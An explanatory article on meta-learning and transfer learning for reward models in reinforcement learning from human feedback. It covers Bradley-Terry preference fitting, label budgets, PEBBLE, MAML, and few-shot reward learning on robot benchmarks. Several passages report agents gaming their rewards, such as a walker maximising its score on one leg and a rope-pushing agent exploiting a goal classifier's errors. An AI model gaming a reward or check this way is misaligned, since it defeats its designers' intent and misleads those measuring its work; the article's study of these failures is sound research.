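# Meta-learning and transfer learning for reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

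## Reward models and why each new task costs labels

A reward model is a learned function that scores a behaviour or response by how well it meets a person's wishes. Developers use reward models to train robots and language models towards goals that are hard to write as a formula. The function learns from human judgements, so a developer who trains a new reward model from scratch for each goal or person must collect new judgements each time. Transfer learning and meta-learning are families of methods for reducing the number of new judgements needed. They reuse what earlier goals or people have in common with the new one, so the developer only needs judgements about the differences.

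In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts, such as the controller of a robot arm) improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. The reward is easy to specify in a board game, since someone wins. It is harder to specify for opening a door, as Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*. If the robot is rewarded only when the door is open, it gets almost no guidance during the long early period before it first succeeds. A formula that combines the angle of the door with the distance from hand to handle gives guidance at every step, but its parts are difficult to balance, and agents find ways to score well without doing what the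 designer meant. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) describe a simulated walker, trained on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward, that reached the maximum score while using only one of its two legs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a reward model in the place of the hand-written formula.

### From comparisons to a policy

People struggle to put a consistent number on a behaviour, but they can usually say which of two behaviours is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system for simulated robots and Atari games on judgements of this kind. It runs three processes side by side:

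1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of trajectory segments, which are short stretches of observations and actions, and shows them to a person as video clips one to two seconds long. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equally good, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the system discards the pair.
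3. The system refits the reward model to all the comparisons it has collected so far.

A preference label is one judgement of which of two behaviours or responses is better. People have to keep providing labels as the policy improves, because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips never showed, where the reward model may be badly wrong. Christiano's group found that collecting feedback during training, instead of all at the start, kept the agent from exploiting the reward model's errors.

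Language models go through a similar sequence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3, with 40 contractors as labellers. The contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, using 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons. Finally, the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO adjusted the language model to raise the reward model's score on 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which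 had 175 billion.

For a robot, the reward model scores each step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps, whereas for a language model it usually scores the whole response once. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the sum lets the fitting procedure spread credit over the steps that recur in preferred clips, which gives the robot a denser signal to learn from. The survey also covers methods, such as direct preference optimisation, that fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

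### The Bradley-Terry model

Something has to connect scores, which are numbers, to labels, which are choices. Nearly all of this work uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) and R(B) for the scores of two clips or responses. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

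Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 points gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

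Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the labels that people actually gave were probable. The usual measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = − Σ [ y(A) · ln P(A preferred to B) + y(B) · ln P(B preferred to A) ]

Here y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0 if the person chose A, y(A) is 0 and y(B) is 1 if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, a label for A adds −ln 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss, and a label for B adds −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the neural network's weights in small steps that reduce the total loss. Each label pushes on the gap between the two scores with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the answer the person rejected. That strength is 0.27 for a label for A and 0.73 for a label for B, so the model learns most from labels it predicted badly.

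Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the same label as well as 2 and 1, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, and Christiano's group rescaled theirs before passing it to the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Under the formula, the chance of a mistaken answer falls towards zero as the gap in scores widens, but a tired labeller can press the wrong key on even the easiest pair. The 2017 system allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random.

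A more awkward assumption is that all the labels reflect a single scoring function. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even after a screening test, according to figures cited by Kaufmann and colleagues. When people disagree, a single reward model learns a compromise between their preferences.

### What a reward model costs

In Kaufmann's survey, data sets range from tens of labels in small studies to hundreds in more complex ones and thousands or even millions in the largest. In Christiano's experiments, simulated robots learned each task from 700 human comparisons. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and each experiment with real people, including those on Atari games, took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

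Robot manipulation has required many more labels, and the standard point of reference is PEBBLE, a method from Lee and colleagues. PEBBLE learns each task from scratch, but it was designed to use few labels, so it is a fair baseline for methods that claim to save labels through transfer. The agent first explores without a task, earning an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. An untrained agent's random movements are nearly impossible to judge, so this exploration gives the teacher more varied and coherent movement in the first clips. The teacher then compares pairs of clips, and the system fits three small neural networks to the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The agent learns with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of all stored steps so that old experience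 stays usable.

On simulated running and walking, 1,400 labels were enough for PEBBLE to match an agent that could see the true reward. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, Lee's group used 2,500 to 10,000 labels for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button. For opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole, they tested 25,000 and 50,000 labels. At three to five seconds a label, a person would need 21 to 35 hours without a break to provide 25,000.

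A scripted teacher, a program that reads the true reward and always prefers the clip with more of it, supplied the labels on these benchmarks. The counts are therefore only a rough guide to how many labels people would have to give. The experimenters set them as upper limits, so a task may have needed fewer. But people might need more, because they cannot separate nearly identical clips as a scripted teacher can: Hejna and Sadigh found that the pairs an algorithm selects as most informative often look identical to a human viewer. When Lee's group acted as the teachers themselves, they chose simpler behaviours and used few labels, 50 for a backflip by a one-legged hopper and 200 for a four-legged robot waving a front leg. The number of labels needed depends on the complexity of the task, and it becomes impractical for manipulation with several stages, such as grasping a handle and then pulling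 it.

Researchers have tried to reduce the number of labels needed within a single task. One approach is to select which pairs to label, usually those on which several copies of the reward model disagree. This has helped in some environments, done about as well as random choice in others, and made the results worse in some of the tasks that Christiano's group tested. Another approach is to restrict the reward model to a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features. Such a model needs far fewer labels, but Hejna and Sadigh argue that it is too simple for realistic manipulation.

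Both approaches still train a new reward model from scratch for each task. A team that has paid for 25,000 labels on opening drawers and now wants the arm to open doors has to start with a randomly initialized reward network and pay for new labels, although much of what the first set taught (approach the handle, grip it, pull) would seem to apply again. Hejna and Sadigh consider about a hundred labels a reasonable number to ask of a person, and in their own experiments they asked human users for between 36 and 100 per task.

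An assistant built on a language model has the same difficulty with new users as with new tasks. InstructGPT's reward model started from a pretrained language model and still used rankings over 33,000 prompts. It learned the overall preferences of the contractors and researchers, which Ouyang and colleagues say are those of a specific group and not a general standard of human values. If a new user likes short, blunt answers and the labellers liked thorough ones, the pooled reward model will score this user's favourite answers too low, and no individual is going to rank responses to thousands of prompts to correct it.

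### Source tasks, target tasks and kinds of novelty

In this literature, a task is one objective to be learned, such as opening a door or satisfying one particular user. A source task is one whose data are already available, such as opening drawers or satisfying users whose comparisons a company has on file. The target task is the new one, here opening a door or satisfying a new user.

Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks to do well on those same tasks, such as a single reward model for drawers and windows. Transfer learning uses what a model has learned on source tasks to learn a target task with less data, for example by continuing to train the drawer model on a modest number of door labels. Meta-learning also trains on source tasks, but with the explicit aim of adapting well to a new task from little data. For each source task, such as drawers, training adapts the model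 using a few labels, checks how well the adapted model predicts other labels from that task, and changes the model so that the next adaptation goes better. For the assistant, each past user would be a source task, and the model would learn to adapt to new users.

Adaptation is few-shot if it uses a handful of labels from the target task, and zero-shot if it uses none. In practice, what counts as "few" varies. Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot experiments in simulated Meta-World tasks used between 200 and 2,500 labels, which is few compared with PEBBLE's budgets but a lot for a person to provide.

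The word "new" covers at least six situations, and they change different parts of the problem.

| What is new | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The drawer robot must open doors | Which behaviour deserves a high score |
| Person | The assistant meets a user who likes short answers | How responses to the same prompt rank |
| Subject domain | An assistant trained on everyday chat must answer legal questions | The content, and part of what makes an answer good |
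| Language | Labels in English, responses in Swahili | The text to be scored, while the person's wishes mostly stay put |
| Robot body | A different arm, with other joints, opens the same drawer | The observations and actions that the reward model takes as input |
| Environment | The same arm meets a heavier drawer in another kitchen | How the world looks or responds to an action |

Hejna and Sadigh formally define tasks as draws from a common distribution. All tasks share the same possible states and actions, but the reward function varies from task to task, and sometimes the physics does too. This definition covers moving from drawers to doors, or to a heavier drawer. A method that meets it can still leave out an arm with an extra joint, because that arm's states and actions differ from those the reward model was trained on.

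## The argument that shared structure need not be learned again

Research on transfer between reward models relies on the expectation that a robot arm trained on drawers will need fewer labels for doors. Written out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. The tasks belong to a family whose reward functions have something in common.
2. Developers can learn what that is from data on the source tasks.
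3. Once they have learned it, little about the target task remains unknown.
4. A few target labels are enough to settle the remainder.
5. The target task belongs to the same family as the source tasks.

If all five are true, the target task needs fewer labels than training from scratch would.

Kaufmann and colleagues state the first premise broadly, saying that many basic human preferences stay the same from one task to another. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot moving around a home, which should avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people whatever its task. They also point out that people can often work out what someone wants from one or a few examples, and attribute this to years of experience with how others do similar things.

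The argument concerns only target labels. A team with no source data must also pay for source labels, and may spend more on them than it saves on one new task.

### Source tasks as a prior

The argument has a counterpart in Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a question before new evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem combines it with the evidence to give a posterior, the distribution afterwards. Here the question is which reward function R a person has in mind, and the evidence is a set D of target labels:

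P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(D | R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(D | R), the probability of the person's answers if R is the true reward function, is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the individual answers. A developer who starts from scratch has only a vague prior P(R), but source tasks can supply a better one.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, gave an early statement of this idea. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone performing the task, and not from comparisons. In their model, each task draws its own reward function from a distribution φ that describes the whole family. Nobody knows φ, so the model begins with a distribution over possible φs and updates it on the demonstrations from all tasks. The same mathematics covers one person who performs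 several tasks and several people who perform one task with different preferences. They used the model to improve estimates for the tasks in their data, but it also implies a prior for a new task:

P(R_new | source data) = ∫ P(R_new | φ) × P(φ | source data) dφ

This averages over the families that could have produced the source data, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

A simplified example shows how many labels such a prior can be worth. Suppose that tasks differ only in one number w, such as the importance of speed, and that each target label amounts to a noisy measurement of w with variance σ². Across the family, w follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ². After n target labels with an average of m, the best estimate of w is

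(n × m + k × μ) / (n + k), where k = σ² / τ²

The source tasks are therefore worth k target labels. If σ² is 4 and τ² is 0.25, k is 16. With 4 target labels, the estimate takes 80% of its weight from the family's mean, and with 64 labels it takes 20%. The prior saves the most labels when the tasks are very similar, and it helps less as target labels accumulate. The formula treats μ and τ² as known, but a developer has to estimate both from the source tasks, and a single source task gives no information about τ², the spread of the family.

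The experiments of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, on very small simulated problems, are consistent with this argument. In one, they kept the total at ten demonstrations and varied the number of tasks from one to ten. Their model's advantage over a program that imitated the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. In another, with one 50-step demonstration per task, the model's advantage again grew with the number of tasks, while a model that assumed the same reward function for all the demonstrations slowly got worse. However, they generated the tasks in the second experiment from a hierarchical distribution of the kind their model assumes, so the first and fifth premises were true by construction.

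Xu and colleagues applied the idea to new tasks, using neural networks that compute rewards from images. They built on MAML, a method that trains a network's starting weights so that a few training steps adapt it to a new task. The starting weights act as the prior, since a few small steps can only reach reward functions near the initial one. For simple linear models, the adapted weights can be exactly the most probable ones given the training data and a bell-curve prior centred on the starting weights. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call this Bayesian interpretation a coarse approximation. It explains why the method might work, but it does not guarantee that the adapted reward is the most probable one.

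### Objections to the premises

The first premise is easy to accept because any two tasks for the same robot have something in common. But the shared structure matters only if it concerns the reward, and tasks with the same robot, room and movements can reward opposite outcomes.

One objection to the second premise is that labels may not determine the reward function, even for a source task. Kaufmann and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable if a different one would lead to exactly the same pattern of human answers. A model trained on drawers might have learned to reward either an open drawer or a handle that moves towards the robot. Both rewards fit the drawer labels equally well, but the second gives the wrong score on a door that opens away from the robot.

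Ordinary training may fail to extract the common structure even when the source data contain it. Xu and colleagues tested this in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to an object or place, or carry an object from one place to another. There were 1,004 training tasks, and the agent received five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives the percentage of new tasks on which the learned reward led to success.

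| How the reward network was trained | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, on the new task's demonstrations | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| On all source tasks pooled, then on the demonstrations | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| By meta-learning on the source tasks, then on the demonstrations | 77.3 | 82.6 |
| By meta-learning on the source tasks only | 20.7 | 25.3 |

Pooling the source tasks led to negative transfer, meaning that it gave a worse result on the target task than training from scratch. Meta-learning on the same source tasks gave a better result. Pooling was only three to five points worse than training from scratch, averaged over three runs, but a second set of experiments also showed negative transfer. The second premise therefore depends on the training method as much as on the data.

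If little remained to be learned after training on the source tasks, as the third premise claims, the agent should have done reasonably well with the meta-learned reward before receiving any demonstrations. The last row of the table shows that it succeeded on only about a fifth of the new tasks in familiar houses. The demonstrations supplied most of what the agent needed to know, and meta-learning let the agent learn it quickly. The third premise is therefore more defensible if it claims that what remains is easy to learn, not that little remains.

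The fourth premise is harder to satisfy with preference labels than with demonstrations, because the answer to a comparison carries little information. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, note that in the ideal case each answer eliminates about half of the remaining candidates for the person's goal. Ten answers without mistakes can therefore single out one candidate from at most 1,024, and mistakes reduce that number. The remaining candidates must also disagree about each comparison. A demonstration contains an action at every step, so five demonstrations may hold far more information than five labels. Neither of the two works on inverse reinforcement learning shows that a handful of preference labels would be enough.

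The fifth premise, that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, is the hardest to check. Xu and colleagues assume it, as is standard in meta-learning. A developer would need target labels to test it, and the method is meant to reduce the need for those labels. If the premise is false, the prior can make the estimate worse. In the example with k = 16, suppose that the target's true w lies 2 away from the family's mean, or four standard deviations. After 4 labels, the prior pulls the estimate 1.6 away from the truth on average, while an estimate from the 4 labels alone has a typical error of 1.

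There is some evidence that a learned prior can help with tasks slightly outside the family it was trained on. In their second set of experiments, Xu and colleagues used a game in which an agent has to reach one of three objects, avoid the other two and keep to preferred terrain. Meta-learning still beat the alternatives when the objects had not appeared in training, though the new tasks differed only mildly from the old ones because they had the same form. In the same game, training from scratch caught up once 20 demonstrations were available, which fits the prediction that a prior becomes less useful as data increases.

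### Three cases

The first premise looks safe for transfer from drawers to doors, but the team has only one source task. Drawer labels alone don't distinguish what all opening tasks share (gripping the handle) from what is specific to drawers (pulling in a straight line). In the object game, Xu and colleagues found that pretraining on a single task did about as well as starting from random weights. The same number of labels spread across windows, cupboards and drawers would be more useful, since they would show that the path of the handle varies while the grip does not.

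Suppose that half of an assistant's past users choose the shorter of two equally good answers 95% of the time, and the other half choose the longer one 95% of the time. A single reward model fitted to everyone learns to score the two answers equally, so it predicts a 50% chance of each choice for any new user. A prior with two types of user does much better after one choice. If a new user picks the shorter answer once, the probability that they belong to the first type rises from 50% to 95%, and the predicted chance that they pick the shorter answer again is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90%. The argument works here because the users' rankings differ along a shared dimension, length. The new user's choice has to reveal a preference about length, so a choice between a true answer and a false one of the same length would not help.

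The outcome also depends on who the past users were. If only 1% of them liked short answers, the probability that the new user does too is 16% after they choose one short answer, 78% after two and 99% after three. If the prior gives such users a probability of exactly zero, no number of labels can raise it.

Ren and colleagues include benchmarks in which a simulated robot has to run either forwards or backwards. A reward model trained only on running forwards is a poor starting point for a person who wants the robot to run backwards, because it first has to unlearn the forward reward. If it scores a forward clip 3 points above a backward one, it predicts a 5% chance that this person will choose the backward clip. When they do, the cross-entropy loss for that label is 3.05, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both clips equally. Pooling labels from both directions doesn't help either,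 because they cancel out. A system that instead carries over how to run, and the fact that the desired direction varies, may need only one reliable label to learn which direction the person wants.

### Five works under one heading

Kaufmann and colleagues group five works under meta- and transfer learning because all five exploit commonalities across objectives. The works carry over quite different things. Hejna and Sadigh carry over the starting weights of a reward model. Xie and colleagues (2018) carry over a classifier that judges whether a robot has reached its goal. Mendez and colleagues (2018) study lifelong inverse reinforcement learning, in which tasks arrive one after another, and carry over reward components that each task weights differently. Runze Liu and colleagues (2023) transfer preferences from a source task to a target task without using target labels. Of these four, only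 Hejna and Sadigh's method adapts a reward model with new preference labels, which is what people usually take the argument to be about.

The fifth work, by Ren and colleagues, adapts a policy, although the survey describes the work as a "broadly applicable meta-reward model", pretrained on diverse tasks so that it can adapt from fewer examples. The system trains the policy in advance on the simulator's true rewards for many related tasks. As an extra input, the policy takes a task code, which is a short list of numbers that stands for the task. For a new task, a person answers ten comparisons, and the system selects the code that best fits the answers.

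The survey's description has some basis, because the system includes a scoring network, which Ren and colleagues fit to preferences on the training tasks with the Bradley-Terry formula. But they use this network only to choose comparisons and to select the code, and no agent trains on its scores for the new task. "Diverse" also overstates the variety, since each benchmark varies one property of the goal (direction, speed or location) and leaves the physics unchanged. The system considers only codes from the distribution of its training tasks, so the method assumes the fifth premise.

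Ten labels can be enough because the policy has already trained on similar tasks with unlimited access to the true reward. A developer who has to train a reward model for a new task, and then a policy on that reward model, should expect to need more.

### Two methods with "meta" in their names

Meta-Reward-Net, a 2022 method by some of the same researchers as the zero-shot work, is designed to get more out of the labels for a single task. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action. Because the value function learns from the reward model's scores, it can overfit to the reward model's errors. Meta-Reward-Net therefore trains the reward model so that the resulting value function also predicts the human labels correctly. This resembles meta-learning in that an outer round of training adjusts the reward model according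 to the result of an inner round. But it carries nothing over from other tasks, and Kaufmann and colleagues discuss it alongside data augmentation, which makes extra training examples out of existing ones.

In Meta-Rewarding Language Models, "meta" refers to judgements about judgements. A language model writes responses, judges them, and then judges its own judgements, so that training can improve its judging as well as its writing. The method is a form of self-improvement. It uses no source tasks, and the model does not adapt to a new person or task.

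## Learning a starting point that adapts in a few steps

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Xu and colleagues built on, uses the source tasks to choose a network's starting weights. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) presents it as a method for any model that learns by gradient descent, which reduces the loss in small steps. The result is an ordinary network that a developer adapts to a new task by ordinary training.

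### The inner and outer updates

MAML splits the data of each source task in two. The model adapts on the support set, and the query set, which holds other examples from the same task, measures how well the adapted model does. For a reward model, both sets contain preference labels. Hejna and Sadigh put 32 labels in each. One round of meta-training has four steps:

1. Draw a few source tasks at random.
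2. For each task i, compute the loss L of the shared weights θ on the support set and take one small step downhill: θᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; supportᵢ). Here ∇L is the gradient, a list of the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and α is the step size. This is the inner update.
3. Compute the loss of the adapted weights θᵢ on the task's query set.
4. Change the shared weights so as to reduce the query losses, added up over the tasks: θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θᵢ; queryᵢ), where the gradient is with respect to θ and β is a second step size. This is the outer update.

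Training then discards the adapted weights and starts the next round from the new θ. The outer update uses only the loss after the inner step, so meta-training can settle on a θ that does badly on every source task before adaptation, provided that one step makes it good.

The outer update is expensive because its gradient has to pass through the inner step. Changing θ changes the point from which the inner step starts, and it also changes the slope that determines where the step goes. By the chain rule, task i contributes

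(I − αHᵢ) ∇L(θᵢ; queryᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss, which records how each slope changes as each weight changes. For a network with a million weights, Hᵢ has a trillion entries. Software avoids writing it out by computing its product with the gradient directly, but this takes an additional backward pass through the network.

Finn and colleagues also tried omitting Hᵢ. This first-order version still computes the slope of the query loss at the adapted weights, but it treats the inner step as a fixed shift. It sped up the network computation by about 33% and lost almost no accuracy. When a network had to tell five kinds of object apart after seeing one image of each, the first-order version scored 48.1%, against 48.7% for full MAML. With five images of each, the scores were 63.2% and 63.1%. The researchers suggest that second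 derivatives in networks of this type are close to zero most of the time.

### A worked example with one weight

Two small tasks show how MAML differs from joint training, which minimises the total loss on all source tasks. Suppose that a model has a single weight x, and that the losses are

shallow task: x² / 2

steep task: 4(x − 1)² / 2

The best weight x is 0 for the shallow task and 1 for the steep one. Joint training gives x = 0.8, where the slopes cancel in x + 4(x − 1) = 0. This is close to the steep task's optimum because an error of the same size produces four times as much loss on that task.

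Now let the inner step size be 0.2. One step on the shallow task removes 20% of the distance to its optimum, while one step on the steep task removes 80%. The losses after the step are therefore

shallow task: (0.8x)² / 2 = 0.32x²

steep task: 4 × [0.2(x − 1)]² / 2 = 0.08(x − 1)²

MAML minimises the sum of these, which is lowest at x = 0.2.

| | Joint training | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
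| Total loss before any step | 0.400 | 1.300 |
| Shallow task after one step: weight and loss | 0.64, loss 0.205 | 0.16, loss 0.013 |
| Steep task after one step: weight and loss | 0.96, loss 0.003 | 0.84, loss 0.051 |
| Total loss after one step | 0.208 | 0.064 |

MAML's start has more than three times the loss of the joint start before the step, but less than a third of its loss after the step. One step is enough to recover from a distant start on the steep task but not on the shallow one, so MAML places the start near the shallow task's optimum.

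*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (2020) derives a general formula for MAML's solution as a weighted average of the tasks' optima. In the example, joint training weights each optimum by the steepness a of its task, and MAML weights it by a(1 − αa)². If the tasks were equally steep, both methods would start at 0.5, and meta-learning would gain nothing over joint training. In the original example, the first-order version of MAML also starts at 0.5 and has a total loss of 0.100 after one step, so it loses part of the benefit.

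MAML has the lower total loss, but a developer whose target resembled the steep task would do better with the joint start. MAML's advantage also fades with further training. With enough data to support 20 steps, the total loss falls below 0.0001 from either start.

### Recognising success from five images

Xu and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations. In the same year, Xie, Singh and colleagues used MAML to learn them from images (*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, 2018). Their goal classifier is a network that estimates the probability that the robot has completed the task from a camera image. To specify a new task, such as placing a fork to the right of a plate, a person supplies five images of the finished arrangement.

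The person supplies only images of success, because most people find it tedious and unnatural to produce images of failure. A network trained only on successes would normally be useless as a classifier, since it can get a perfect score by answering "success" to everything. To prevent this, the researchers put only successes in the support set and both successes and failures in the query set. The outer update then favours starting weights from which a step on a few successes also teaches the network to reject failures. For arranging objects, the researchers used 122 source tasks with about 25 successes and 45 failures each. They put the arm in a random position in every image so that the network would learn to ignore the arm.

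Because the classifier's probabilities were not always reliable, the reward was zero unless the probability passed a threshold tuned on separate validation tasks. In a simulated 3D world, agents trained on this reward reached the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials. When the reward was instead the similarity between the current view and the five images, agents succeeded in 33.0% of trials with raw pixels and 44.0% with compressed versions of the images.

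In a second simulation, a gripper had to push a rope into a given shape. The median error was 0.27 with the classifier as the reward, 0.54 with the pixel comparison and 0.16 with the true distance. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the agent got a high score from the classifier with the wrong shape. Xie and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the classifier's errors, much as agents exploit hand-written rewards. A good starting point reduces how many examples a classifier needs, but it does not prevent the agent from exploiting the classifier's errors.

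They also tested the method on a real robot arm with objects that were absent from the training images. The robot predicted a video of each candidate movement's result and chose the movement whose predicted outcome the classifier scored highest. It did substantially better with the classifier than with the image comparisons. About half of the failures on single arrangements came from the video prediction or the planning rather than the classifier, and the most common failure involved unfamiliar objects elsewhere on the table.

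### From images to preference labels

An image of success can show only an end state. Hejna and Sadigh give the example of driving, where people care about safety and comfort along the way as well as the destination. People can express such preferences by comparing two clips. Hejna and Sadigh's method keeps MAML's two updates and uses the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy as the loss L.

Meta-training used ten Meta-World tasks, each with 25 variations that placed objects and goals in different positions. A scripted teacher provided 6,000 labels per variation, or 1.5 million in total. The clips came mainly from expert controllers with some random noise in their actions. In about two thirds of the recorded episodes, the controller was performing a different variation or task from the one being labelled. The training data therefore included plenty of competent movement towards the wrong goal, so the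 reward model had to learn what distinguishes one goal from another.

The system learns a new task in a repeating cycle. The policy acts for 5,000 steps, and the teacher then compares 8 to 20 pairs of clips, usually pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagree. The system resets the reward model to its meta-trained weights and adapts it to all the labels collected so far, stopping once the model predicts 95% of them correctly. If 40 adaptation steps are not enough, the system switches to a standard optimiser. The policy then continues training on the adapted reward.

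The label budgets for the six new tasks were 200 each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. With a scripted teacher, the policies succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all tasks. They matched an agent trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE produced no useful policy with the same budgets. It needed 20 times as many labels to reach a similar level, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a twentyfold saving. On three of the tasks, the meta-learned model did nearly as well with half its budget.

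The method also worked for a simulated cheetah that had to run at 1.5 metres per second, after meta-training on ten other speeds. It needed about 100 labels, whereas PEBBLE had not come close after 1,000. The transfer was easy because the new speed lay between two of the training speeds. The comparison also put PEBBLE at a disadvantage, because Hejna and Sadigh left out its initial exploration phase, which they acknowledge helps with locomotion. They left it out of all their experiments because it made little difference to manipulation.

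A baseline called "Init" tests whether the reward model needs to return to its meta-trained weights in each cycle. Init starts from the same weights but keeps training them as new labels arrive, as PEBBLE does. It generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method on the manipulation tasks, and it came close to the full method on the cheetah.

The difference may come from how MAML works. Meta-training prepares one particular set of weights for fast adaptation, and weights reached after several more rounds of training may not adapt as well. The early rounds also rely on clips from a clumsy policy. A model that continues training from there keeps what it learned from those clips, while one that starts afresh fits the early and late labels together. But Init also uses a different optimiser from the start, so the reset may not account for the whole gap.

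### Human labellers and a real arm

The smaller budgets allowed a person to replace the scripted teacher. One user, who already knew the benchmarks, trained policies for four tasks: moving a point to a hidden goal, reaching a hidden goal with a two-jointed arm, closing a window and closing a door. The user trained four policies side by side, two with each method, and answering all the questions took between 22 minutes and about an hour per task.

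Hejna and Sadigh made three changes for human users. Users could skip pairs that were too hard to judge, but skipped pairs still counted towards the budget. On the window and door tasks, the system picked the first half of the pairs at random so that fewer of them would look alike. The policy also trained for longer between rounds of questions.

On the window and door tasks, the user skipped fewer pairs and agreed more often with the true reward when working with the meta-learned model, probably because the clips were easier to judge. The meta-learned reward drove the arm towards objects from early on, so one of the last pairs in the window task showed a closed window beside an open one. The corresponding PEBBLE pair showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. A good starting point can therefore improve the quality of the labels as well as reduce the number needed.

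PEBBLE failed completely at the window-closing task when trained on human labels. Four users then trained the two-jointed arm with 48 labels per policy, and the meta-learned model did better than PEBBLE for each of them. It performed worse for users whose labels agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time, though four people are too few to establish that threshold with any confidence.

Meta-learning did less well on closing the door. PEBBLE made real progress on this task from human labels, and Hejna and Sadigh think this is because the arm can close the door by slamming into it. The meta-trained reward instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, which is sensible for most of the source tasks but unnecessary here. They describe the reward model as over-regularised, meaning that its starting point kept it too close to what it had learned from the source tasks. Human labels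 can correct this in principle, but the correction is harder when a method relies on a few small steps from the starting weights.

The researchers trained policies in simulation with scripted labels, using 200 for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block, and then tested them on a real Franka Panda arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal in centimetres, with the reported spread.

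| Task | Meta-learned reward | PEBBLE | Distance that counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 ± 4.1 | 10.5 ± 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.9 ± 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 ± 17.5 | 28.0 ± 6.5 | 5 |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 9.7 | 5 |

The arm came closer to all four goals with the meta-learned reward, but none of its averages with that reward met the researchers' definition of success. Part of the error may come from the move from simulation to a real arm, which affected both methods. For example, the camera set-up probably located the block more accurately near the second pushing goal. These results support the claim that meta-learning beats training from scratch with the same labels, but they are weak evidence that 200 or 2,000 labels are enough for a real arm.

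### When it beats ordinary pretraining

PEBBLE had no source data, so the comparison with it cannot show whether the benefit came from MAML or from the source data. Hejna and Sadigh did not test the obvious alternative, which is to train one reward model jointly on all the source labels and then fine-tune it on the target labels. Init is not a substitute for that test because it starts from weights that MAML produced. Xie and colleagues also did not compare their classifier with one that had ordinary pretraining on the same labelled images.

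Joint pretraining does badly when the source tasks require different outputs for the same input. Finn and colleagues illustrated this with sine waves, where each task was to reproduce a wave with its own height and horizontal shift. When adapted to a new wave from five points, a network pretrained on all the waves badly overfit the points, but the MAML network did not. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the MAML network continued the wave into the other half, so it had evidently learned that the answer would be a wave.

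The same problem appeared with simulated robots that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction, where joint pretraining sometimes did worse than random starting weights. On the five-object image test, a fine-tuned pretrained network scored 28.9% with one image of each object, while MAML scored 48.7%. With five images of each, the gap narrowed from 20 points to 13.

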